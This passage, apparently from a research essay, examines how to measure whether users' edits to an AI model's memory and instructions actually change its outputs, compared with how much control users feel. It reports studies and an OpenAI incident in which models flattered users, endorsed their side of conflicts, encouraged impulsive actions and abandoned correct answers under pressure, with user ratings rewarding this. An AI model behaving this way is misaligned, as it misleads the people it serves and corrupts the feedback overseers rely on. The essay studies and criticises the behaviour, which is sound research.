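An experiment could separate these explanations by changing two things independently. Suppose a single attitude lies behind both scores, and each unit of it adds *a* points to the control score and *b* points to the trust score. Anything that changes the attitude should then change the two scores in the same proportion:

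change in trust / change in control = b / a

Researchers could randomly give some people a working memory page and, separately, plant factual errors in the answers some people receive. The results might look like this, again with invented numbers.

| Change to the assistant | Change in control score | Change in trust score | Trust / control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory page added | +0.6 | +0.3 | 0.5 |
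| Errors planted | −0.1 | −0.8 | 8 |

A single attitude can't easily explain ratios of 0.5 and 8, so these results would favour treating control and trust as two constructs. They wouldn't show whether control causes trust, because the memory page might raise trust directly, for instance by making the company look honest.

Cheng and colleagues' experiment with the labels allows a rough version of this test for performance trust (belief in the adviser's capability) and moral trust (belief in its integrity). Flattery raised both by 0.68 points. Believing that a person had written the reply raised performance trust by 0.56 and moral trust by 1.09. The ratio of the increase in moral trust to the increase in performance trust was 1 for flattery and about 1.9 for the label, which suggests that people distinguish the two. However, the margins of error are wide, and Cheng and colleagues did not test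 the ratios.

The nearest equivalent for control and trust is Ain and colleagues' experiment with video recommendations, which changed perceived control but had too few participants to show whether trust changed with it.

### Higher ratings for flattery

Two scores can be distinct and still both rise when an assistant behaves badly. Researchers have tested this with sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree with users or flatter them when it shouldn't.

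In Cheng and colleagues' live-chat experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight turns. The researchers instructed one version to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified. People who talked to the flattering version felt about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale and were about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers better, were more willing to use it again, and gave it higher scores for performance trust (by 0.43) and moral trust (by 0.45).

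On the performance scale, participants rate whether the AI is dependable, capable, consistent and meticulous, according to Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same title. Both versions used the same model, so the higher score is poor evidence of greater capability. However, some participants may have been in the right in their conflicts. Because the other version always disapproved, the experiment also can't distinguish liking flattery from disliking being told off.

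Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, dealt with the second problem by including a neutral AI with the same instructions on tone. In one of their five studies, 391 people discussed a personal situation and then rated four kinds of support. The flattering AI scored higher than the neutral one on three of them:

- esteem, meaning validation, by 0.73 standard deviations
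- emotional support by 0.54
- certainty about what to do by 0.39

On informational support, meaning practical advice and new perspectives, the difference was 0.07 and not significant.

In another of the studies, 500 people tried three unlabeled AIs, one flattering, one neutral and one challenging, and 54.6 percent chose to continue with the flattering one. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging AI more often said it gave the most objective advice. In a three-week study of 1,364 people, users of the flattering AI found their conversations more helpful than users of the neutral one did. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 out of 7, against 5.70).

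*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) comes closest to testing a steering instruction. Naveed and Fain gave GPT-5.4-mini one of three written personas, or none. The "objective" persona instructed the model to put accuracy above agreement and to hold its position unless the user offered a good reason to change it. A user could save much the same text as a custom instruction.

The instruction worked. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the objective persona ended up correct on 81.9 percent of questions, compared with 59.6 percent for the unmodified model. Their general knowledge was about equal when nobody pressed them. But when 200 people discussed policy questions with the assistants, they rated the objective persona lower than the unmodified model on five-point scales, by 0.78 points for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust. An evaluator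 with only these ratings would conclude that the instruction had made the assistant worse.

The most flattering persona was correct only 8.7 percent of the time under pressure, yet its ratings did not differ significantly from the unmodified model's. In Lee and See's terms, trust had poor resolution. People had little chance to notice the difference in accuracy, because they discussed matters of opinion, such as a four-day working week, and did not see the answers to the factual test.

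Naveed and Fain also can't tell whether people disliked the disagreement itself or the way the assistant expressed it. No one in their study had asked for an objective assistant. Someone who saves an instruction asking for one, like the people in Skjuve and colleagues' study who wanted pushback, may be delighted when the assistant objects.

### Ratings in real use

A company that trains or selects its models by user approval can build this preference into the product. OpenAI did so with a GPT-4o update that it finished releasing on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing three days later. The updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

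OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this reached users. The update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. Before the release, the update did well on standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, though some expert testers thought it felt slightly off. OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and it sided with the users and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

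Steering was involved in the problem and was also part of OpenAI's remedy. OpenAI had seen memory make flattery worse in some cases, although it had no evidence of a broad effect. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the withdrawal, the company offered users more control over ChatGPT's behaviour. More control helps people who want less flattery, provided the assistant obeys them, but Ibrahim and colleagues' results suggest that many others would choose more flattery.

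Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for a similar pattern among people using Anthropic's Claude. They had a language model search a sample of 1.5 million conversations for "disempowerment potential", meaning that the exchange could lead users to believe something false, hand over a moral judgement, or let the AI make a personal decision for them. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, distorted beliefs, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations.

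To see how users felt about such conversations, the researchers examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Interactions with moderate or severe potential of any of the three kinds received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

The ratings diverged when there were signs that the harm had actually happened. Users gave below-average ratings when they seemed to have adopted a judgement or taken an action that wasn't really their own, such as sending a partner a message that Claude had written, but above-average ratings when they seemed to have adopted a false belief. Sharma and colleagues explain that the signs of distorted judgements and actions often included expressions of regret. The low ratings therefore partly follow from how the researchers identified these cases. People who had adopted a false belief usually didn't know it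 was false, so they had no reason to complain.

Someone who wrongly believes that an assistant has deleted their diagnosis may likewise give the conversation a thumbs-up.

These ratings are limited evidence of what people prefer. Each one covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a different answer. Anthropic also points out that people who give ratings may not be typical users.

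### Whether separate scores would help

Supporters of the recommender questionnaires can reply that these cases are evidence for their approach. A thumbs-up is the kind of single score they wanted to replace. OpenAI looked at ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, none of which shows why people like an answer. If Ibrahim and colleagues had measured only the share of people who chose each AI, their results would have clearly favored flattery. Their separate scores showed that people felt better understood but no better informed.

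The reply is a convincing criticism of thumbs-up ratings but a weaker defence of separate constructs, because scores on these often moved together. Naveed and Fain measured respect, satisfaction and trust separately, and all three were higher for the unmodified model than for the more accurate one. Scores on both of Cheng and colleagues' trust scales rose with flattery. In Ibrahim and colleagues' study, the score for practical advice and new perspectives, which flattery doesn't provide, was the one that didn't rise. This suggests that evaluators learn more from specific questions, such as whether users expect a deleted fact to affect later answers, than from another general scale.

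Perceived control may be especially easy to raise with flattery. An assistant that gives in whenever a user objects should score well on a statement such as "I can get the assistant to answer the way I want." Users who agreed with that statement would be right, because their objections change even the assistant's correct answers. None of these flattery experiments measured perceived control as a main outcome. Adding a few such statements to Naveed and Fain's design would show whether people feel most in control of the assistant that is least likely to correct them.

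## The case for measuring perceived control and actual influence together

Evaluators can both ask users and test the output. Recommender researchers trace an effect from the system to the user's perception and then to the user's experience. Evaluators can keep this method and add a measurement of actual influence at the start. For each person and edit, they would measure what the edit changed and ask the person what they believe it changed.

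### Where influence fits

The framework from Knijnenburg and colleagues has a place for this measurement because it starts with an objective aspect of the system that researchers deliberately change. ResQue starts with users' perceptions, so an evaluator who uses it alone has nothing to check users' answers against.

Knijnenburg and colleagues measured users' perceptions partly to explain puzzling results. In an earlier comparison of six recommender algorithms, users found the one with the best predictions least helpful. In another comparison, of five algorithms, users were most satisfied with the least accurate.

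With an assistant, a user's edits can also fail to affect the outputs. If a new memory page doesn't make users more satisfied, their edits may have changed nothing, they may not have noticed the changes, or they may not have cared about them. Asking users can distinguish the last two cases, but only comparing outputs with and without the edits can reveal the first.

In the TasteWeights study, Knijnenburg and colleagues entered the objective aspect into their model as a label, such as "friend sliders" or "no sliders". Two people with the same sliders could have had very different influence, for instance if one moved all of them and the other barely touched them. A joint test would add each person's measured influence to the model:

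edit applied → actual influence → noticed change → perceived control → trust and satisfaction

The framework also includes behaviour, meaning what users do. An assistant's behaviour after an edit belongs at the other end of the chain.

The framework would also need a pass mark. Knijnenburg and colleagues present it as a guide for explaining user experience and say it is not a standard performance test. A company that wants to know whether its delete button works needs a test the button can fail, and measuring the button's actual influence would provide one.

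### One edit, step by step

No one has yet run the full test, but it could go as follows:

1. Each participant makes an edit that they actually want, such as asking for shorter answers. They write down which later answers it should change and which it should leave alone.
2. A computer randomly decides whether the edit takes effect.
3. Researchers choose requests of both kinds and send each one to two copies of the account, one from before the edit and one from after it. Every request starts a new conversation.
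4. Judges who don't know which copy wrote a reply score it for the intended change and for side effects.
5. The participant predicts how many of 40 replies will show the intended change with the edit, and how many without it.
6. The researchers show a random half of the participants some replies from both copies, side by side.
7. Everyone answers questions about control, transparency, trust and satisfaction.

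Participants have to make their prediction before they see the display, because otherwise half of them could see the answer there. Predicting may also make people think harder about control than usual, so a small extra group could skip it. When the computer has switched the edit off, the two copies are identical, so any difference between their replies shows how much the scores vary by chance.

Judges can score side effects with the goal-space method or a simple checklist, but hiding which copy wrote a reply doesn't remove every bias. Guo, He and Quan (2026), in *Before Bringing It Up*, tested a prompt that has a companion chatbot check whether a memory is valid, permitted and useful before mentioning it. Two language models compared 400 pairs of replies without being told which version wrote each one. Both picked the new prompt's replies more often, one by 15 percentage points and the other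 by 23. Guo and colleagues linked differences in the scores to model family, and they plan a human evaluation because these scores don't show what users would prefer.

Participants are probably the best judges of the intended change, since they know what they meant. They should score the replies after the questionnaire, so that reading the replies doesn't affect their answers to it.

The random display in step 6 is useful because seeing a memory may itself affect people's ratings. Xu and colleagues cite research in which people judged a chatbot with memory more favourably when they could see what it remembered than when they couldn't. If everyone saw the comparison, an evaluator couldn't separate the effect of the edit from the effect of the display.

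### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A user saves the instruction "give me one recommendation, not a list". The assistant gives a single recommendation in 26 of 40 replies with the instruction and in 10 of 40 without it. The user had predicted 32 and 8.

actual influence = 26/40 − 10/40 = 0.65 − 0.25 = 0.40

believed influence = 32/40 − 8/40 = 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60

calibration gap = 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20

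The gap has two parts. The user overestimated by 0.15 how often the assistant would follow the instruction, and underestimated by 0.05 how often it would have given one recommendation without the instruction.

With 40 replies from each copy, the measured influence has a 95 percent margin of error of about 0.20. The true influence could be from 0.20 to 0.60 and the true gap from 0 to 0.40, which is barely enough evidence that the user was wrong. Four times as many replies would halve the margin. Averaging the gap over 100 users would reduce the error from sampling replies to about 0.02, although differences between users would add more error. An average can also mislead, because if one user overestimates their influence by 0.3 and another underestimates it by 0.3, their average gap is zero.

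Suppose mean perceived control is 5.6 out of 7 among people whose edit works and 5.4 among people whose edit the computer has switched off. Actual influence is 0.40 in the first group and zero in the second, but the control scores hardly differ. If scores within each group have a standard deviation of 1.2, a randomly chosen person from the first group would have about a 55 percent chance of scoring higher than one from the second, compared with 50 percent if the groups did not differ. Researchers would need about 565 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

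Such a small difference could mean that people had no way to see whether the edit worked, or that the questions measure something else, such as how pleasant the settings page is. The scores of people who saw the replies side by side would help distinguish these explanations.

| Edit | Perceived control, replies not shown | Replies shown, if people had lacked evidence | Replies shown, if the questions measure something else |
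|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 5.6 | 5.8 | 5.7 |
| Switched off | 5.4 | 3.6 | 5.5 |

In the first case, the company should make the effects of edits visible, and the questionnaire is worth keeping. In the second, the evaluator needs better questions.

### What to repair

Each combination of results would point a developer to a different repair.

| Actual influence | Believed influence | Perceived control | Likely repair |
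|---|---|---|---|
| None | High | High | Fix the edit, and remove any message confirming that it worked |
| None | None | Low | Fix the edit |
| High | Low | Low | Show users what the edit changed |
| High | High | Low | Look for a limit elsewhere, such as a hidden rule or a missing undo button |
| High, even where the user didn't want it | High | High | Narrow the edit's scope |
| None | None | High | Rewrite the questions about control |

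The first case is the most urgent because users who believe a failed edit worked may need a warning as well as a fix.

Satisfaction can be low even when the assistant follows an instruction and the user accurately judges its effect. Someone may ask for blunt criticism, correctly predict how often they will get it, and dislike it when they do. The developer shouldn't weaken the instruction in response, but could offer a preview of its effect before the user saves it.

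A company can find out whether the users who feel in control are the ones whose edits work only by running the output test and the survey on the same people. Using different people would be simpler, but the company would then have only averages to compare. Suppose edits work well for half the users and do nothing for the other half. The average influence and the average control score could both look acceptable, even if the people who felt most in control were the ones whose edits had failed.

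### Studies that come close

*Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (Lee and Kahng, 2025) measured people's sense of control and the effect of their edits in the same study. Sixteen students in South Korea each wrote instructions for a language model that moderates online comments, once with an ordinary editor and once with a tool that suggested test comments and revisions. Lee and Kahng then ran the original instructions and each student's final version on 20 comments from real websites. The students labelled the same comments to show what they had wanted.

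| Measure | Ordinary editor | New tool |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions changed by the student's edits, out of 20 | 3.25 | 4.25 |
| Match with the student's own labels (F1 score, where 1 is perfect) | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Sense of control (1–7) | 5.31 | 5.94 |
| Students who rated the statement about whether the AI reflected their adjustments 6 or 7 | 6 of 16 | 13 of 16 |

The new tool significantly improved both the match with the students' labels and the students' ratings of whether the AI reflected their adjustments. It did not significantly change their sense of control or the number of changed decisions. With only 16 people, the study could easily have missed a real difference in control, but the result is some evidence that a specific question about the edit is more useful than a general one.

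Four students changed none of the 20 decisions with the ordinary editor. Lee and Kahng compare group averages, which can't show whether those four felt less in control than the rest. The students also didn't predict how many decisions would change, so a calibration gap can't be calculated. None of the students had an inactive editor.

In *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025), 80 people wrote instructions for an emotional support chatbot and predicted how strongly it would show traits such as empathy. The researchers compared these predictions with scores calculated from the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Participants misjudged 11 of the 15 traits that the researchers could analyse. They expected the chatbot to be more empathetic and honest, and less sycophantic, than the scores indicated. Their predictions still correlated with the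 scores, so they had some idea of which instructions would produce more of a trait.

Half of the group saw a chart of the scores before chatting. They reported more trust in the chatbot afterwards (5.60 out of 7, against 5.13 for the other half), but they didn't revise their instructions more often or feel better able to predict its behaviour. The difference is weak evidence that the chart increased trust, because trust didn't rise significantly more during the study among those who saw it.

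In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026), a larger follow-up by the same researchers, 246 people read instructions written by the researchers, predicted the chatbot's traits and rated them again after a ten-minute chat. Chatting didn't make people more accurate in the first session, which had no chart. On a scale from −1 to 1, their typical error with an ordinary assistant was 0.57 before the chat and 0.63 after. Among people who never saw a chart, confidence in their predictions still rose by 0.41 points out of 7 by the end of the study, and trust rose by 0.27. People who saw a chart in the second session were somewhat more accurate, and their confidence didn't rise.

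This is good evidence that confidence can grow without accuracy, but activations are a doubtful measure of influence. One participant gave a chatbot the highest possible rating for empathy because its replies read as kind, although the chatbot's activation score for empathy was negative on every turn. Karny and colleagues count this as a large error, but a user who wanted kind replies might reasonably say that the chatbot provided them. The studies also measured how strongly a trait appeared without comparing that to its level in the same chatbot before the instructions.

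A fourth, longer study, *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (Quan, Ding and colleagues, 2026), gave 19 people a companion app for 14 days and collected 1,093 sessions. The app estimated users' emotions, and users reported their own. The accuracy of the estimates had little to do with how well people felt understood. People felt understood when the app explored their situation and acknowledged their feelings. The study did not measure the effect of an edit, but a warm reply to a correction could similarly mislead users into thinking the correction had worked.

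Mozilla's YouTube study came closest to including an inactive control, since it randomly assigned some volunteers to a "placebo" group whose button had no effect. But Mozilla reports its audit and survey results separately, so readers can't tell whether people felt more in control when their button had more effect.

### Switching off someone's edit

An inactive control deceives people who don't know it is inactive, and the deception can cause harm. For example, someone who believes they have deleted a diagnosis may let a relative use the account. Researchers should never secretly switch off the deletion of real sensitive information, however useful the results would be.

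Researchers can avoid this by having participants delete an invented fact, as in Xu and colleagues' study of forgetting. For harmless edits, such as shorter answers, they can say at the start that some edits won't work during the study and reveal at the end which ones. Mozilla's public description of its experiment listed the placebo group, and its notes for participants explained the random assignment. Researchers can also apply everyone's edit at a random time within two weeks and tell participants about the delay in advance.

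Telling participants that their edit may be inactive makes the results less realistic, because they will look for signs of it, while ordinary users mostly assume that a button works. The study would overestimate how well perceived control tracks influence in everyday use. This bias is acceptable if the aim is to test the questionnaire, because a scale that can't detect an inactive edit even among suspicious participants is very unlikely to do so among ordinary users.

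Privacy is also a difficulty, because the most realistic requests come from people's own chats, and judges may then read about someone's health or marriage. In *Report from Dagstuhl Seminar 23031* (2023), Bart Knijnenburg asked more generally how studies can protect participants and still produce robust results. Participants could choose the requests themselves and remove names, or score the replies on their own devices and send back only the scores.

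### Delays, updates and cost

A test on the day of the edit can miss later failures. In Quan and colleagues' study, the companion forgot some of users' corrections. One of Mozilla's volunteers used YouTube's tools to get rid of medical videos and was inundated with them a month later, according to TechRadar's *Study suggests YouTube's dislike button isn't doing what you want*. Evaluators should repeat the comparison after about two weeks and again after a month, since OpenAI allows up to 30 days for some deletions. They should ask people for a new prediction each time, because they may have changed their minds about whether the edit worked.

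The model may change between those dates, and the same instructions can produce different behaviour in different versions. An influence of 0.40 is therefore a result only for the version tested. Researchers can keep the comparison fair by alternating requests between the two copies of the account, so that an update affects both equally. But they can't prevent an update from making users' predictions wrong, even if those predictions were accurate for the old version.

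Cost is a serious objection. With 200 people and 80 replies per person on each of three dates, judges would have to read 48,000 replies, which would take 800 hours at one minute each. Automated judges could score most of the replies, with people checking a sample and any replies on which two automated judges disagree. Recruiting participants is expensive too. Karny and colleagues paid each person $7 for about 35 minutes and kept the chats to ten minutes partly because longer sessions would have cost too much. A company could reasonably reserve the full test for controls whose failure would harm someone, such as deletion, and use cheaper output tests for instructions about tone.

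Outside researchers usually can't copy an account, keep the model version fixed or switch off an edit. They can build their own assistant on a company's model and control its memory completely, but then they are testing their own memory system. They can also create pairs of new accounts with the same history, as Kaplan and colleagues did on TikTok, but those accounts have no real users whose beliefs the researchers could measure. A browser extension like Mozilla's comes closest to a test with real users because it can randomly withhold an instruction before it reaches the company, but it can't undo a deletion or stop the company's background processes from writing a memory.

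### Requiring editable memory by law

In *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) propose that governments regulate the interfaces of AI agents. They examined 22 systems and identified six design patterns that a law could require, including memory that users can inspect and edit. They note that the law already requires some interface elements, such as one-click unsubscribe buttons in marketing emails. They think good design alone may not be enough, because a company could remove a useful control for convenience or after a test suggested it was bad for business.

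They want the memory controls to be easy to find and suggest regulating how many clicks it takes to reach them. A regulator could count the clicks in minutes, but a low count would be weak evidence that people can find the controls. Xu and colleagues found that a page can be two clicks away and still be somewhere most people don't look.

Feng, Kim and colleagues also say that evaluators should verify that a required pattern exists and behaves as expected. For editable memory, a regulator would need evidence on several points:

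- The page shows everything stored about the user that can affect answers. In Jarin and colleagues' audit, ChatGPT revealed many details that were missing from its page.
- A correction changes the answers it should change and leaves others alone.
- After a deletion, the assistant behaves like one that never had the information, and still does so a month later.
- People who want to change a memory can find the control without help.
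- People can predict roughly what an edit will do.

The first three points require output tests and some access to the company's systems, including test accounts and records of what the assistant retrieved for an answer. The last two require real users. Perceived-control scores wouldn't be enough for any of the five.

A regulator should be careful about setting a target for the calibration gap. A company could reach a gap of zero by telling users, truthfully, that its delete button does nothing. The rule would have to set a minimum for actual influence before setting a maximum for the gap. It would also have to exclude instructions that an assistant should refuse.

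Companies' general claims about control are harder to verify. In early 2026, OpenAI's Q&A page on memory told users, "You're in control of what ChatGPT remembers". Zaman and Hoque contrast this claim with their finding that few memory updates followed a direct command. That finding shows who initiates the updates, but users who never ask for a memory could still have control if they can see and delete it afterwards. To test OpenAI's claim, a regulator would need to know what happens when users try to do so.
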